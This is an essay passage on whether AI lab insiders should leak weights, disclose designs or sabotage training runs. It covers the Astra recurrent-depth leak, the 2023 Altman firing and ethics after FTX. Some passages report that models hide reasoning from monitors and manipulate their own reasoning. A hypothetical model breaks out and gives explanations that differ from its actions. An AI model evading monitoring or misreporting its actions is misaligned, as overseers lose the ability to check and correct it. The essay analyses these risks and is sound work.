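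The published lags probably understate how early the engineer's leak would be. Epoch AI can score only models that have been run on enough public tests, and labs don't always release their best models. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on tests with private questions, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, though its data are imperfect. If the engineer leaked an unreleased model, she might be making it public most of a year early.

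The calculation also assumes that someone will eventually publish an equally capable model. AISI warns that its results can't predict whether open-weight developers will match the big jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. If developers decide that some abilities are too dangerous to publish, a leak releases abilities that the public might never have had. A leak could also shorten later lags, because open-weight developers could start from the leaked model.

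The argument that a leak would hardly matter because of the short lag also implies that it would hardly help. If researchers can download an equally capable model in four months, the leak brings their work forward by only four months. Research on the faults of one particular model, such as whether it deceives its developer, is an exception because it can't be done on a substitute, but an evaluator inside the lab can do much of it without anyone publishing the weights.

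### What happened after earlier leaks

In February 2023 Meta offered its language model LLaMA to researchers who applied for access. About a week later somebody posted the weights online for anyone to download. Hobbyists soon had the smaller versions running on laptops, and programmers adapted the model for many uses. In June two US senators wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, asking how the leak had happened and warning of fraud and other misuse. In July Meta released the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to use. Something similar happened to the French company Mistral in January 2024, when an employee of one of its customers leaked an older model. There is no sign that either leaker was worried about AI safety.

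No catastrophe followed either leak, and LLaMA gave many researchers without big budgets a model whose internals they could study. But LLaMA was never a leading model. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than two weeks after the leak, and Epoch AI gives GPT-4 126 points, compared with 113 for the largest Llama 2 model, which was an improvement on LLaMA. GPT-5.5 Pro, from April 2026, scores 159, or 46 points above Llama 2. That lead is nearly six times the gap between the best open-weight and closed models in early 2026. LLaMA could write passable text, while current models can break into computer networks. The episode is good evidence that weights spread quickly and stay available, but it doesn't show that a leak today would be as harmless.

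### The leak of Astra's design

An insider can also reveal how a model works without releasing the model. On 1 September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* disclosed that OpenAI had used a method called recurrent depth in Astra, its newest model. According to Perfil's *OpenAI despidió a tres investigadores*, the story relied on a source familiar with Astra's development. The public doesn't know who the source was or whether they wanted to warn people, hurt OpenAI or gossip, but the case can still show what such a leak does.

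A conventional model passes information through its layers once, writes a small piece of text, and starts again. A model with recurrent depth sends the information back through some of the layers before writing anything. According to Understanding AI, a model that uses 100 layers twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200 layers, while needing less memory. In some studies, such models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, according to Kahn (2026) in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*. But more of the reasoning happens where nobody can read it, which makes the model harder to monitor.

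Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might copy the method and take it further until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

Pachocki replied the next day in a post quoted in Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026), writing, "I want to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting." He said that OpenAI had limited its use of the method to keep the model's reasoning legible, and that the longest chain of calculations Astra performs for each piece of text was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He thought monitoring might well become harder, but for other reasons. In "An Alien Mind", published four days later, he explained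 that models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, are learning to manipulate their own reasoning, and can solve more problems without writing anything down.

The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka gave him some support, pointing out that reusing layers doesn't by itself hide a model's written reasoning, and that building a bigger model can also reduce how much it needs to write. But the alarm had some basis, since OpenAI's own safety report on Astra, which Understanding AI quotes, describes "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

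Rivals learned little about the method itself. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* notes that academics had been studying it since 2023 and that one published model already used it. But rivals did learn that OpenAI considered the method good enough for its flagship, which they couldn't have learned from the papers. A company that had dismissed the method now had a reason to try it, and one that believed an exaggerated account might go further than OpenAI had. Nobody has shown that any company did either because of the story. Still, Pachocki's worry points to a real problem for leakers, who can't control how a journalist describes a design or what competitors conclude from it.

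The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed after its inquiry into the leak also thought the story did harm. Korbak and colleagues don't explain how it "undermined" their work on limits, but companies will more readily agree to avoid a method while each believes the others aren't using it. Criticising the article supports the three researchers' denial, and Pachocki had an interest in blaming the press. But the two sides opposed each other in the later dispute and still agreed that the story had made restraint harder.

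The story may also have done some good. It made outsiders pay attention to monitorability, and Daniel Kokotajlo used it to urge Pachocki to lead the industry towards a common standard. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reports that Pachocki told reporters that week that OpenAI had been talking to outside organisations about possible standards. Those talks may have begun before the leak, so it would be wrong to credit the leaker with them.

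### Evidence that gives rivals nothing

Outsiders could have learned from OpenAI's safety report that Astra was harder to monitor, without learning how OpenAI had built it. Independent testers also didn't need Astra's design to find that it was far better than other models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

Pachocki himself had endorsed this kind of disclosure as one of about forty co-authors on a 2025 paper, led by Korbak and Balesni, that asked developers to test how well people can follow a model's reasoning and publish the results. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, including OpenAI, must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, according to TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026). The report must cover the company's tests and include five randomly chosen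 samples of inputs and outputs from each test. An employee who knows that a report leaves out a bad result can say so without revealing anything about the model's design.

Labs make a similar distinction. When Anthropic gave METR's staff "employee-like access" in the autumn of 2026, it told its employees to share information with them, except about model architectures, which it thought too likely to leak. The exception limits what METR can explain, but METR can still test whether a model misbehaves and whether people can detect the misbehavior.

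Evidence that a model is dangerous can also help people cause harm. A test report may include a working attack on real software, or instructions for making something dangerous, and an insider would have to remove those details before showing it to anyone who doesn't need them. A rival can learn what is possible even from the result alone. Sometimes the design itself is the danger, and nobody can explain the problem without describing it. That explanation should go to an official or evaluator who can keep it confidential.

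Most of the engineer's evidence is easier to handle. She could show a regulator what the model did when it broke out, how its explanations differed from its actions, and when she warned her managers. If they replied in writing that the safeguards would hold, an investigator could ask what they had based that on, and the reply would be of no use to a rival.

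## Was the firing of Sam Altman a case of the curse?

The firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 is a poor example of the unilateralist's curse, because only OpenAI's board could remove him and four directors had to agree. But they acted in secret, on evidence they had barely checked. Although they had the legal authority that an engineer lacks, staff and investors pushed them into taking him back within five days.

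### Five days in November

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. It restructured in 2019 to raise capital, but the non-profit's board stayed in charge. The independent directors held no equity, as OpenAI (2023) noted when it announced the firing. Under the bylaws, a majority could remove any director without warning.

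The board had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors fired Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board. They said publicly that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay in his job. He quit within hours, Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had received little notice of the firing.

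Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. He and Brockman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate, but the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team. Sutskever and other employees signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the directors reversed Altman's firing and resigned. By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed it, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

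The threat to resign was a little softer than the headlines suggested. InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter* quotes the signers as writing that they "may choose to resign". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) noted that the Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee. But the signers had somewhere to go. SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis. Here's what you need to know* reported that, according to their letter, Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone at OpenAI. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that Microsoft had also signalled it wouldn't oppose Altman's return to OpenAI.

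On Tuesday 21 November the board decided to rehire Altman and Brockman. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Larry Summers joined the board. Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct and did not get his board seat back until March 2024.

### What witnesses said under oath

The best evidence about the decision comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company and Altman of betraying its non-profit mission. Sutskever answered questions for the case on 1 October 2025, and a LessWrong user posted the released pages as *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*.

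Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. Removing him wasn't feasible until several directors had left and most of those remaining were "not obviously friendly with Sam". After Sutskever raised his concerns with the independent directors, they asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent them a 52-page memo that opened by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying, undermining his executives and setting them against each other. He did not show it to Altman, because he felt Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

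Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever also repeated her claim that the start-up investor Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. She had apparently heard this from another executive, whom Sutskever never asked about it. In the memo he had suggested several people the board might talk to, but he didn't recall the directors discussing this. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't spoken to the people he named, he said it hadn't occurred to him. He now thinks that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

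He called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way.

Two incidents from that weekend explain some of the anger at the board. Executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever remembered Toner replying, in even more direct terms, that it would be consistent. Sutskever could imagine extreme cases in which she would be right, but he was sure this wasn't one of them. The board also held a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was very unhappy about this. He remembered the other directors, especially Toner, being more supportive, but the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

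Toner, McCauley and Murati also testified at the trial in spring 2026. Toner described "a pattern of behavior" concerning Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause, according to Fortune (2026). McCauley said that the board had heard of a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. The Mendocino Voice (2026) also reports her testimony that the directors increasingly doubted they could oversee the for-profit company, when the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Murati recalled Altman telling one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

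Murati's testimony supports Sutskever's memo less than it seems to, because she supplied most of the memo's evidence. Toner and McCauley add more, since they could also draw on their own dealings with Altman. Sutskever had a financial reason to protect OpenAI. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that he valued his stake at about $7 billion. He also thought the company was probably paying his lawyers. He repeated his accusations anyway, which makes them more believable.

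Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used this testimony to attack Altman's credibility. They therefore had no reason to draw out anything in his favour. The jury found in May that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted that verdict and dismissed his claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*, so no one had to decide whether Altman had misled his board.

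### Was the dispute about safety?

Many people believe that the directors fired Altman to stop him from racing towards dangerous AI. That story came mostly from anonymous sources. In the first days after the firing, Fortune (2023) relayed a Bloomberg report that Altman and Sutskever had clashed over how fast to commercialise AI and how to limit the harm to the public.

The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the investigation, which attributed the firing to a breakdown of trust and not to concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. The lawyers concluded that the directors who fired Altman had acted within their discretion, but had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or giving him a chance to respond. Taylor told reporters that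 those directors had acted in good faith and had not foreseen all the instability that followed, according to OODA Loop (2024).

WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". This means only that the board didn't have to fire him, though supporters took it as vindication. A board may reasonably dismiss a chief executive it can't trust even when it isn't required to. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* recounts Toner and McCauley's complaint that employees, the press and the public never got to see WilmerHale's report. Outsiders therefore can't check how well the company's summary reflects the investigation.

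Toner gave her fullest public account in a podcast in May 2024. She accused Altman of withholding information from the board, misrepresenting events and sometimes lying outright. According to Fortune (2024), she said, for example, that the directors had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched. She also said that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund and had given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She said he had an innocent explanation for each incident, but that after years of this "all four of us" concluded that they couldn't believe him (quoted in Gizmodo). Taylor responded by citing WilmerHale's finding that safety was not the reason for the firing.

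Toner and WilmerHale may both be right. The directors could hardly oversee safety if the chief executive misinformed them about it, and they thought such oversight would soon matter much more. They could have fired him for that reason without thinking that any particular product was dangerous. WEVE reports that Sutskever made a similar connection at the trial, testifying that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI.

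### Did the directors act alone?

The firing was arguably a case of the curse. Four people took a drastic step that affected hundreds of employees, billions of dollars of investment and perhaps the development of AI. They consulted almost nobody outside their circle, and 97% of the staff then objected. Sutskever had waited until the board's membership suited his plan. Earlier boards could have removed Altman but hadn't. If a board's membership changes often enough, it may eventually have a majority in favour of a harmful step that every earlier board would have rejected.

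But no director could fire Altman alone. Since he and Brockman would presumably have voted against the firing, all four of the other directors had to support it. Suppose that firing Altman had a value of −1 and that the directors' errors were independent and followed the bell curve used earlier. If any one of the four could have fired him, there would have been a 50% chance that at least one wrongly did so. If all four had to agree, the chance would have been about 0.06%. However, requiring all four to agree would also have blocked a good dismissal, with a value of +1, about half the time.

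The three independent directors relied partly on the same memo, so their errors were correlated. If half the variance in each director's error came from a shared source, the chance of a wrong dismissal would rise to about 2%. If all of it did, the chance would be 16%, the same as for one person deciding alone. The directors could have reduced this risk by interviewing the people Sutskever named in the memo.

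The subject of the directors' complaint also makes the curse less likely. They were judging whether Altman had been honest with them, which they were better placed to know than his staff or investors were, whereas the engineer has to forecast what a future model will do. The directors had much less insight into whether firing him would do any good, and they seem to have made their worst mistake in judging that, even if they were right about his honesty.

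In the curse's basic model, people share a goal and differ only in their estimates of what would serve it, but the firing was partly a struggle for control of a company. Altman had been trying to get Toner off the board, so firing him also protected her seat. The staff and investors had much larger personal interests in the outcome than she did.

### Why did the board lose?

If the curse was not the main cause, the directors may have failed because they prepared badly, because their opponents had too much money at stake, or because they could never have used their legal power effectively. The table lists what one would expect to see in each case.

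| Explanation | What one would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateralist's curse | Others could have taken the same step but held back, and the boldest person decided for everyone | Only the board could fire Altman, and four directors had to agree, though earlier boards had not acted |
| Poor preparation | The directors act on unchecked evidence, are surprised by the reaction and have no convincing explanation ready | All of this happened |
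| Financial interests | The people with the most to lose lead the opposition, and evidence about Altman's honesty hardly moves them | Investors pushed hard for his return, but most employees hadn't seen the evidence |
| Power on paper only | Staff and investors can take the work elsewhere, so even a careful dismissal fails | Microsoft offered jobs to everyone, but the directors never tested the threat |

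Poor preparation is the explanation with the most direct support, from both Sutskever and WilmerHale. The directors also misjudged their allies. They made Murati interim chief executive after she had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but she soon wanted to bring him back. When Altman asked her by text whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, she replied, "Sam this is very bad", according to Newsday. In their letter, the staff complained about the directors' competence and their decision to replace Murati within two days.

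The directors had a reason for some of the secrecy, since Altman could have rallied investors and staff before the vote if they had warned him. That risk doesn't explain why they stayed vague after the announcement, when secrecy no longer protected them and employees were deciding whose side to take. McCauley testified that the board had heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup".

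Money surely mattered too. The firing put at risk a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and would have let employees sell their shares for cash. Venture capital firms feared their investments could become worthless. A reporter for Fortune (2023) understood that one of these firms had helped draft the staff petition, but didn't name it. These financial interests don't show what any particular employee was thinking. Sutskever testified that he wasn't worried about his own shares that weekend. Employees may also have signed out of loyalty to Altman, or because they thought the directors were wrecking a place where they liked working. And an employee who saw that nearly all her colleagues were leaving had good reason to sign, regardless of what she thought of Altman, because there would soon be little left to stay for.

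It is harder to tell whether a better prepared board would have won. It might not have, given that Altman was still running the company in the summer of 2026, after four former insiders had accused him under oath of dishonesty. But it is much easier to keep a successful chief executive than to bring back one whose dismissal people have accepted, so the directors might have done better if they had published examples of the dishonesty they alleged on the first day.

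The most likely explanation is that Microsoft's job offer gave employees the means to undo the decision, the share sale gave them a motive, and the directors gave them no good reason to accept the firing.

### How LessWrong and the EA Forum read it

Writers on LessWrong and the EA Forum began arguing about the firing as it unfolded, and some thought the board was right. One LessWrong commenter argued that Altman had been about to take control of the board. In October 2023 Toner had published a paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, and Altman used it to seek her removal. With her gone, he could have appointed directors of his choice. On this view, the other directors discovered that they briefly had enough votes to stop him and had to act at once.

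The commenter also had an explanation for why the directors hadn't acted earlier. Altman had helped build the structure that allowed the board to fire him, which was good evidence that he meant to respect it, so the directors had reason to trust him until he changed his mind.

Sutskever's later testimony supports only part of this account. He did wait for a favourable majority and thought Altman would suppress any challenge he heard about. But he had found Toner's paper close to "obviously inappropriate" and at some point supported removing her, so Altman had some reason to count on his vote.

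Another commenter asked why the directors were in a hurry. If they had four votes out of six, they could have blocked Toner's removal and taken time to investigate. The commenter who had defended the board replied that an open vote would have started the fight anyway. That may be true, but a board with a secure majority could still have interviewed a few witnesses first. The hurry makes more sense if Sutskever's vote was not secure, but a majority that might not last a week was a weak basis for replacing a chief executive.

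Even sympathetic readers struggled to understand why the directors said so little. One thought that public opinion shifted visibly each time a plausible account of their reasons came out, and that the directors could have gained a lot by confirming any of these accounts. When Toner finally gave her reasons in 2024, the LessWrong post *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* examined them claim by claim.

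One commenter on the EA Forum was more critical of effective altruists' part in the affair. The commenter wrote that they had given OpenAI money and credibility in return for a board seat, without good enough reason to trust Altman, and had then mostly avoided criticising him until directors with links to the movement fired him without warning. The commenter couldn't decide whether effective altruists should get better at politics or do less of it and act more on principle, and added that perhaps they had been in a weak position and had done as well as anyone could have expected.

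The second lesson is more convincing. If the directors had objected openly each time they thought Altman misled them, they would have had a written record to show the staff in November. Altman might have forced some of them out sooner, but his reasons would have been easier for everyone to see.

### Does Altman's return show that the board was wrong?

The staff revolt is weaker evidence against the decision than its size suggests. Suppose an observer initially thinks the firing was equally likely to be right or wrong. If staff would revolt 90% of the time after a wrong dismissal and 60% of the time after a justified but unexplained one, the revolt lowers the chance that the board was right only from 50% to 40%. If money and loyalty would have produced a revolt in both cases, it is not evidence either way. The letter would have been much more informative if its 747 signatories had read Sutskever's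 memo.

Sutskever's change of sides doesn't settle the matter either. He wrote at the time that he deeply regretted taking part and never meant to harm OpenAI, and he later testified that he had signed the letter to try to save the company. But two years after the firing, he still stood by his main complaint about Altman. Toner and McCauley also stood by their criticism, saying after the review that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable", according to Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024).

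The directors are still responsible for the outcome. Altman returned, and three of the directors who had tried to restrain him gave up their seats. If the directors were right about him, they made OpenAI harder to oversee, and moving more slowly might have avoided that.

An engineer who wants her lab's board to stop a training run can learn from this. Even if she persuades every director, other people have to carry out the decision, and they may refuse if they first hear of it when it is announced. She can reduce that risk by giving the directors evidence they can check themselves and the names of first-hand witnesses, and by asking how they would explain a pause to the staff.

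She might also conclude that if even a board with full legal authority can't restrain a lab, only sabotage will. But the staff and investors who overturned the board's open decision would have even less reason to accept a secret one by an employee.

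## Should people who fear catastrophe break ordinary rules?

A person who fears a catastrophe should usually keep to the ordinary rules against lying, stealing and breaking promises. She can rarely tell whether breaking them would make the catastrophe less likely, and other people need to be able to trust her. Some effective altruists and rationalists made this argument long before the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, and the collapse, which caused large financial losses, gave them an example. The argument is weakest when keeping a rule would let a disaster happen.

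### The expected-value argument

Suppose the engineer thinks that a broken contract, a crime and her own years in prison would together be as bad as 100 deaths. About eight billion people are alive, so she could offset that harm by lowering the chance of extinction by one in 80 million. If she also counts people who would otherwise be born in later centuries, an even smaller reduction is enough, so this reasoning could justify breaking almost any rule.

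The calculation leaves out the chance that she makes things worse. Suppose an act of sabotage has a 10% chance of lowering the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. Counting only that benefit, it saves 800,000 lives on average. But it might also raise the risk by a full percentage point, perhaps because the lab responds by shutting its most worried staff out of decisions.

| Chance that the act backfires | Expected lives saved | Expected lives lost | Net effect |
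|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800,000 | 0 | 800,000 saved |
| 0.5% | 800,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 saved |
| 1% | 800,000 | 800,000 | none |
| 2% | 800,000 | 1,600,000 | 800,000 lost |
| 5% | 800,000 | 4,000,000 | 3,200,000 lost |

To know whether to act, she would have to distinguish a 0.5% chance from a 2% chance of something that has never happened. Higher stakes would not help her decide, because counting a thousand times as many people would multiply both the lives saved and the lives lost by a thousand. Sabotage would still do harm on balance in the last two rows.

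Higher stakes remove a safeguard. In an ordinary dispute at work, the certain harm of breaking a promise outweighs a speculative benefit, so an employee who is unsure keeps the promise. If she thinks eight billion lives are at stake, that harm becomes too small to affect her calculation, and her decision depends on a guess that breaking the promise has, say, a 1% chance of saving them.

She could fairly reply that she is just as ignorant about the effects of doing nothing, so uncertainty alone doesn't show that she should follow the rules. A defender of the rules also has to show that people who break them for the greater good tend to err in one direction, or that they cause harm they leave out of their calculations.

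### What happened at FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried said he planned to give away about 99% of his wealth. William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, had introduced him to the movement. Bankman-Fried founded Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency hedge fund, and co-founded FTX, where customers deposited money to trade. Appeal judges said he assured those customers that their funds were safe while he was spending the money on property, political donations and investments (quoted in The Spokesman-Review, *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*).

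FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. A year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on two counts of fraud and five of conspiracy, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. According to Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal*, the court found that customers had lost more than $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders $1.3 billion. Bankman-Fried lost his appeal in June 2026 and turned to the Supreme Court in September.

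His petition, described in The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026), claims that FTX always had enough assets to repay its customers and that they have since got their money back with interest. The appeal judges had already rejected this defence. They held that the fraud was complete once he moved customers' deposits to Alameda, even if he meant to repay them. Morally, too, a person who secretly gambles with other people's savings wrongs them even if he wins, because they never agreed to the bet.

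### Bad ethics or ordinary fraud?

Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends on its results. Naive consequentialism means breaking ordinary moral rules whenever one's own estimate of the results favours it, while ignoring the chance that the estimate is wrong, the precedent the act sets and the trust it destroys. The usual example is a doctor who kills one patient and uses her organs to save two others, overlooking how hospitals would suffer once patients learned that doctors do this.

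Many people thought Bankman-Fried had reasoned like the doctor. If his gamble paid off, he could give away billions, and if nobody noticed, customers would lose nothing. Kaplan said at the sentencing that he "made a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught". He also damaged the causes he claimed to serve. *Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill, 2024) says that more than a million people lost money, dozens of projects could not use funding they had received or been promised, and honest people in the movement found it much harder to do good.

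Effective altruists disagree about how much Bankman-Fried's ethics explain his fraud. One commenter on MacAskill's reflections argued that a group made up mostly of effective altruists had committed the fraud, at least partly because of consequentialist reasoning. The commenter added that effective altruists had committed more than 10% of the largest financial frauds in history, despite being about a millionth of the world's population. But a list of the largest frauds is short, so one or two cases can produce a figure like that. Another commenter said that the crimes were Bankman-Fried's alone and that the movement was one of his victims, though this commenter was also advising the movement on how to protect its reputation.

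MacAskill puts more weight on incentives and weak controls. FTX had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer, and it operated in a poorly regulated industry. Fraud is more common than people assume, and white-collar criminals often have good reputations beforehand. Three of Bankman-Fried's deputies pleaded guilty, and everything MacAskill had heard about one of them suggested that he was kind, thoughtful and honest.

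These explanations are compatible, since weak controls made the fraud easy and a belief in the greater good may have made it easier to excuse. Nobody can establish what Bankman-Fried really thought, and he may not have known which of his motives was decisive.

### Distrusting one's own calculation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, warned about such mixed motives 14 years before the collapse. In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he suggests that evolution shaped people to seek power while sincerely believing that it is for everyone's benefit, which he calls running on "corrupted hardware". Revolutionaries start out convinced that they are better than the corrupt rulers they replace, and then become corrupt themselves. A person's feeling that it would be righteous to seize power is therefore little evidence that it would be.

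He proposes a paradoxical-sounding rule that people shouldn't cheat to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when doing so would benefit the tribe. He avoids the weaker wording "when it seems to benefit the tribe" because everyone who wants power would say that in their case it really does. He still considers himself a consequentialist, and thinks people get better results if they don't let themselves reason that the end justifies the means. He lists "stealing from banks to fund my altruistic projects" among the things he says he doesn't do.

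His warning fits Bankman-Fried, who gained money and fame from his crimes, better than it fits the engineer, who would probably lose her career. But she might enjoy overruling managers who had ignored her, or being the person who saved the world. Yudkowsky adds that creatures who overestimated how much their self-interested acts harmed others would need the opposite rule, or they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. His argument therefore depends on which way people tend to err. An employee who fears losing her job tends to err towards silence, and a rule that made her more reluctant to speak would make that error worse.

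Someone without selfish bias could still pursue the wrong goal. In *EA is about maximization, and maximization is perilous* (2022), published two months before FTX collapsed, Holden Karnofsky argues that maximising one thing means setting aside everything else, which is a terrible idea unless one is sure it is the right thing. Effective altruists want to do as much good as possible, but they can't reliably define or measure good. They disagree, for example, about whether a future with more people would be better or worse.

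Karnofsky doubts that everyone would be persuaded by the obvious reply, that people who maximise correctly will be honest because honesty usually leads to better results in the long run. Utilitarians are consequentialists who judge results by how much wellbeing they contain. Even if 80% of the utilitarians in effective altruism concluded that their theory supported honesty, he thinks the other 20% could make the movement unusually deceitful and weaken the majority's reasons for staying honest. He thought effective altruists mostly behaved well because they were moderate people with a mixture of values, not because their ideas gave them enough guidance. A reader objected that wanting to be liked and to live a normal life pushes people towards moderation more strongly than anything pushes them towards extremes. That may be true of most people, but FTX showed how much damage a few exceptions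 can do.

MacAskill drew a similar conclusion after the collapse. In *A personal statement on FTX* (MacAskill, 2022), he wrote that clear-thinking effective altruists should strongly oppose "ends justify the means" reasoning, and warned, "If you think that you're the exception, you're duping yourself." He gave two reasons in his 2024 reflections. First, even a utilitarian should be extremely sceptical of reasoning that departs wildly from common-sense morality, because common-sense norms contain a lot of accumulated wisdom. Second, utilitarianism is only one plausible moral theory, so a person who isn't sure of it should respect common-sense prohibitions as well as weigh consequences. The second reason goes further than Yudkowsky's, because it means a lie might be wrong even if it worked.

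### What other people rely on

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test for people who judge acts by their results. In *Integrity for consequentialists* (Christiano, 2016), he says that when he considers an option, he imagines that choosing it makes everyone know he is the kind of person who would. If he is tempted to reveal a friend's secret, he asks how bad it would have been if the friend had known he would reveal it and so had never told him.

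The engineer can apply this test to sabotage. Her lab gave her access to its systems because it expected her not to damage them. If it had known she would wreck a run she thought reckless, it would have denied her that access, and she could not have used it to do any good either. The lab may also draw conclusions about other employees who share her concerns.

Christiano argues that the test still matters even if she expects to keep the act secret, because people react more strongly to cheating that they were unlikely to catch. They have seen fewer such cases, so each one affects their opinion more, and deterring it takes a harsher punishment. If the chance of discovery falls from 50% to 5% but people react ten times as strongly, the expected damage to trust stays the same. He thinks the damage disappears only in the rare case where nobody could detect the act, infer it from her character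 or learn anything from it about people like her.

However, Christiano's test allows exceptions. He treats breaking a promise as a harm, often a very large one, that can be outweighed, and he says he would probably lie if refusing to answer a question would itself give away a secret. Someone who believes that everyone may die can therefore weigh eight billion lives against a broken promise, which repeats the original calculation.

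The 2022 Effective Altruism Forum post *Consequentialists (in society) should self-modify to have side constraints* tries to close this gap. Side constraints are limits that a person won't cross even for a better result. The post points out that people find it easier to trust someone who abhors lying than someone who avoids lying to protect her reputation. A consequentialist who wants that deeper trust has to actually come to abhor lying, which means giving up the option of recalculating whether to lie when the stakes rise.

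Six years after his essay, Christiano still broadly endorsed it but was more sympathetic to moral norms that don't depend on consequences. He suspected that his earlier attempts to derive every norm from its consequences had involved some motivated thinking. He was less sure about the whole subject, but still thought the conclusion that people should act with integrity was unusually robust.

### Hare's two levels and rule consequentialism

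The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare worked out a theory of this kind long before the rationalists, as a reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare distinguished two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles they have learned, such as keeping promises. At the critical level, they work out which principles would have the best results, or what to do when two principles conflict. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited knowledge and no selfishness, who could think critically about every decision. Humans lack time and information and easily deceive themselves, so Hare thought they should do most of their critical thinking when they are calm and rely on their principles in a crisis.

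Hare thought a good surgeon would find it unthinkable to kill a patient for organs, rather than calculate whether to do it, and that her patients are safer as a result. Chappell, a philosopher who defends consequentialism, similarly distinguishes what is worth wanting from what is useful to want. Utilitarians can hold that only wellbeing matters in itself and still have good reason to care about honesty for its own sake.

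By Hare's standards, the engineer is badly placed to invent an exception because she is frightened, has three weeks, and can't discuss sabotage freely. She would do better to ask what principle she would have chosen a year earlier for all employees in her position, before she knew which side of the dispute she would be on.

Rule consequentialists go further than Hare, who thought that the act with the best results was still the right one, even if people should seldom trust themselves to identify it. They would call that act wrong if it broke one of the rules that work best when people generally accept them. A rule that let employees sabotage any work they believed could cause a catastrophe would hardly be one of those rules, because it would also permit sabotage by fearful staff at vaccine factories and nuclear power stations. A rule requiring employees to report the danger to someone who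 can check it would prevent some of the same disasters and do much less harm when the employee is wrong.

Critics, notably the philosopher J. J. C. Smart, call this rule worship. If results are the reason for having a rule, it seems irrational to follow the rule when breaking it would clearly do more good. Part of the answer, on Hare's theory, is that people rarely know clearly that breaking a rule would do more good. But the objection still has force when they do.

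### How this differs from the unilateralist's curse

If the engineer were the only person able to damage the run, the unilateralist's curse would not arise, because it comes from random errors spread across many people who can each act. The arguments about integrity would still apply, because she could deceive herself about her motives, her managers would still have relied on her, and other people might follow her example in cases where they were wrong.

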